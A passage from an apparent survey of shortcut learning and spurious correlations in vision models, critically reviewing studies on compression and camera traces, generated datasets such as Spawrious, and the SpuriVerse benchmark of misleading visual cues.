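Gurung and colleagues argue that their findings should transfer to larger and more complex data, because they don't expect the learning algorithm to behave fundamentally differently there. They admit that factors missing from their images could outweigh the ones they studied. They also found the same trends on combinations of digits and attributes left out of training, and take this as confirmation that their models learn representations like those of real CLIP models. This conclusion seems too strong,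 since two models can handle new combinations for different reasons.

The realistic settings reproduced CLIP's known failure, which is better evidence, although other causes might produce the same failure. A direct test would be to rewrite the captions of real photographs, for instance by sometimes leaving out the most salient object, and train CLIP on the result. Gurung and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it.

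In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) changed a correlation in real photographs. They studied the barely noticeable traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can correlate with content. For example, photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land.

They began with a version of the matching rule in which they recompressed the ImageNet photographs using 22 settings, assigned one to each class, and varied how often an image received its class's setting. The stronger the correlation, the more easily a probe could read the compression setting from the trained network, and the more the setting interfered with recognising the content. Traces they had not manipulated, such as those of resizing and camera make, also became easier to read.

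For a more natural test, they took about 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera data and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. From these they selected three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The association between camera settings and topic, measured by Cramér's V (0 for independence, 1 for a perfect association), was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets.

They trained a model on each set in the same way as CLIP, then had each model search for another photograph of the same subject taken with a different type of camera. They measured interference by how much the result depended on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original. Interference was consistently higher with the strongest correlation and tended to be lower with the weakest. So the main prediction from synthetic datasets, that a stronger correlation makes a model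 rely more on the shortcut attribute, held for millions of real photographs.

However, the three sets differed in more than the correlation. Stojnić and colleagues strengthened the correlation by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, which also changed the mix and probably the variety of subjects. The recompression experiment avoids this problem because it used the same photographs throughout, while the comparison of the three sets avoids the recompression experiment's main weakness.

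Traces like these could also spoil a rendered dataset. Suppose a researcher renders 9,500 images that follow a pattern, then adds 500 counterexamples a month later, saved with a different compression setting. A network could then learn to use the compression to tell which images break the pattern. Saving every image with the same software and settings avoids this.

### Photorealistic images from a generator

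With text-to-image models, researchers can choose the combinations of attributes, as they do in CLEVR, but get pictures that look like photographs. *Spawrious*, by Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2025), has about 152,000 generated images in which the class correlates with the background. In some versions each class has its own background, and in others a group of classes shares a group of backgrounds. Methods designed to protect accuracy on the rarest combinations of class and background performed poorly on Spawrious.

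Labels for images generated from prompts are less exact than CLEVR's, which come from the scene itself, because they record only the requested content and the image may not match it. Lynch and colleagues used an image-captioning model to remove unsuitable pictures, but any faults that model missed could remain. The generator also fills in details the prompt leaves out, such as pose and lighting, and these may follow correlations in its training data.

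Stojnić and colleagues found some evidence for such hidden correlations. They trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, all saved with the same compression. The networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduced traces of this processing that went with particular subjects in its training photographs.

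Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, compared photographs directly with generated images. They began with GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 questions about photographs. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which one or more of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue.

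This test is lenient because it uses only ten images on each side. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would pass by luck 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent such models would pass about 34% of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have no real effect.

Fifteen models correctly answered 17% to 35% of the questions about the original photographs and 24% to 50% of those about generated images with the same cues. They answered 68% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly, and guessing would score 41%. Nearly all the models found the generated images easier, perhaps because they were simpler. How the researchers chose the photographs also matters. GPT-4o scored lowest on the photographs, at 17%, as expected given that the researchers selected them from its errors, but it came third on the generated images.

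Generated images were also useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model on the generated images for most of the cues, then tested it on photographs with other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78%. Training on photographs instead raised it to 46%, but there was only one photograph per cue.

The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues and looking at the whole scene, but they tested it on only about 25 photographs. The obvious answer was also wrong in every training example with a cue, so the model may have learned just to avoid that answer. This would also explain why its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Adding generated images in which the obvious answer is correct would help separate the two explanations.
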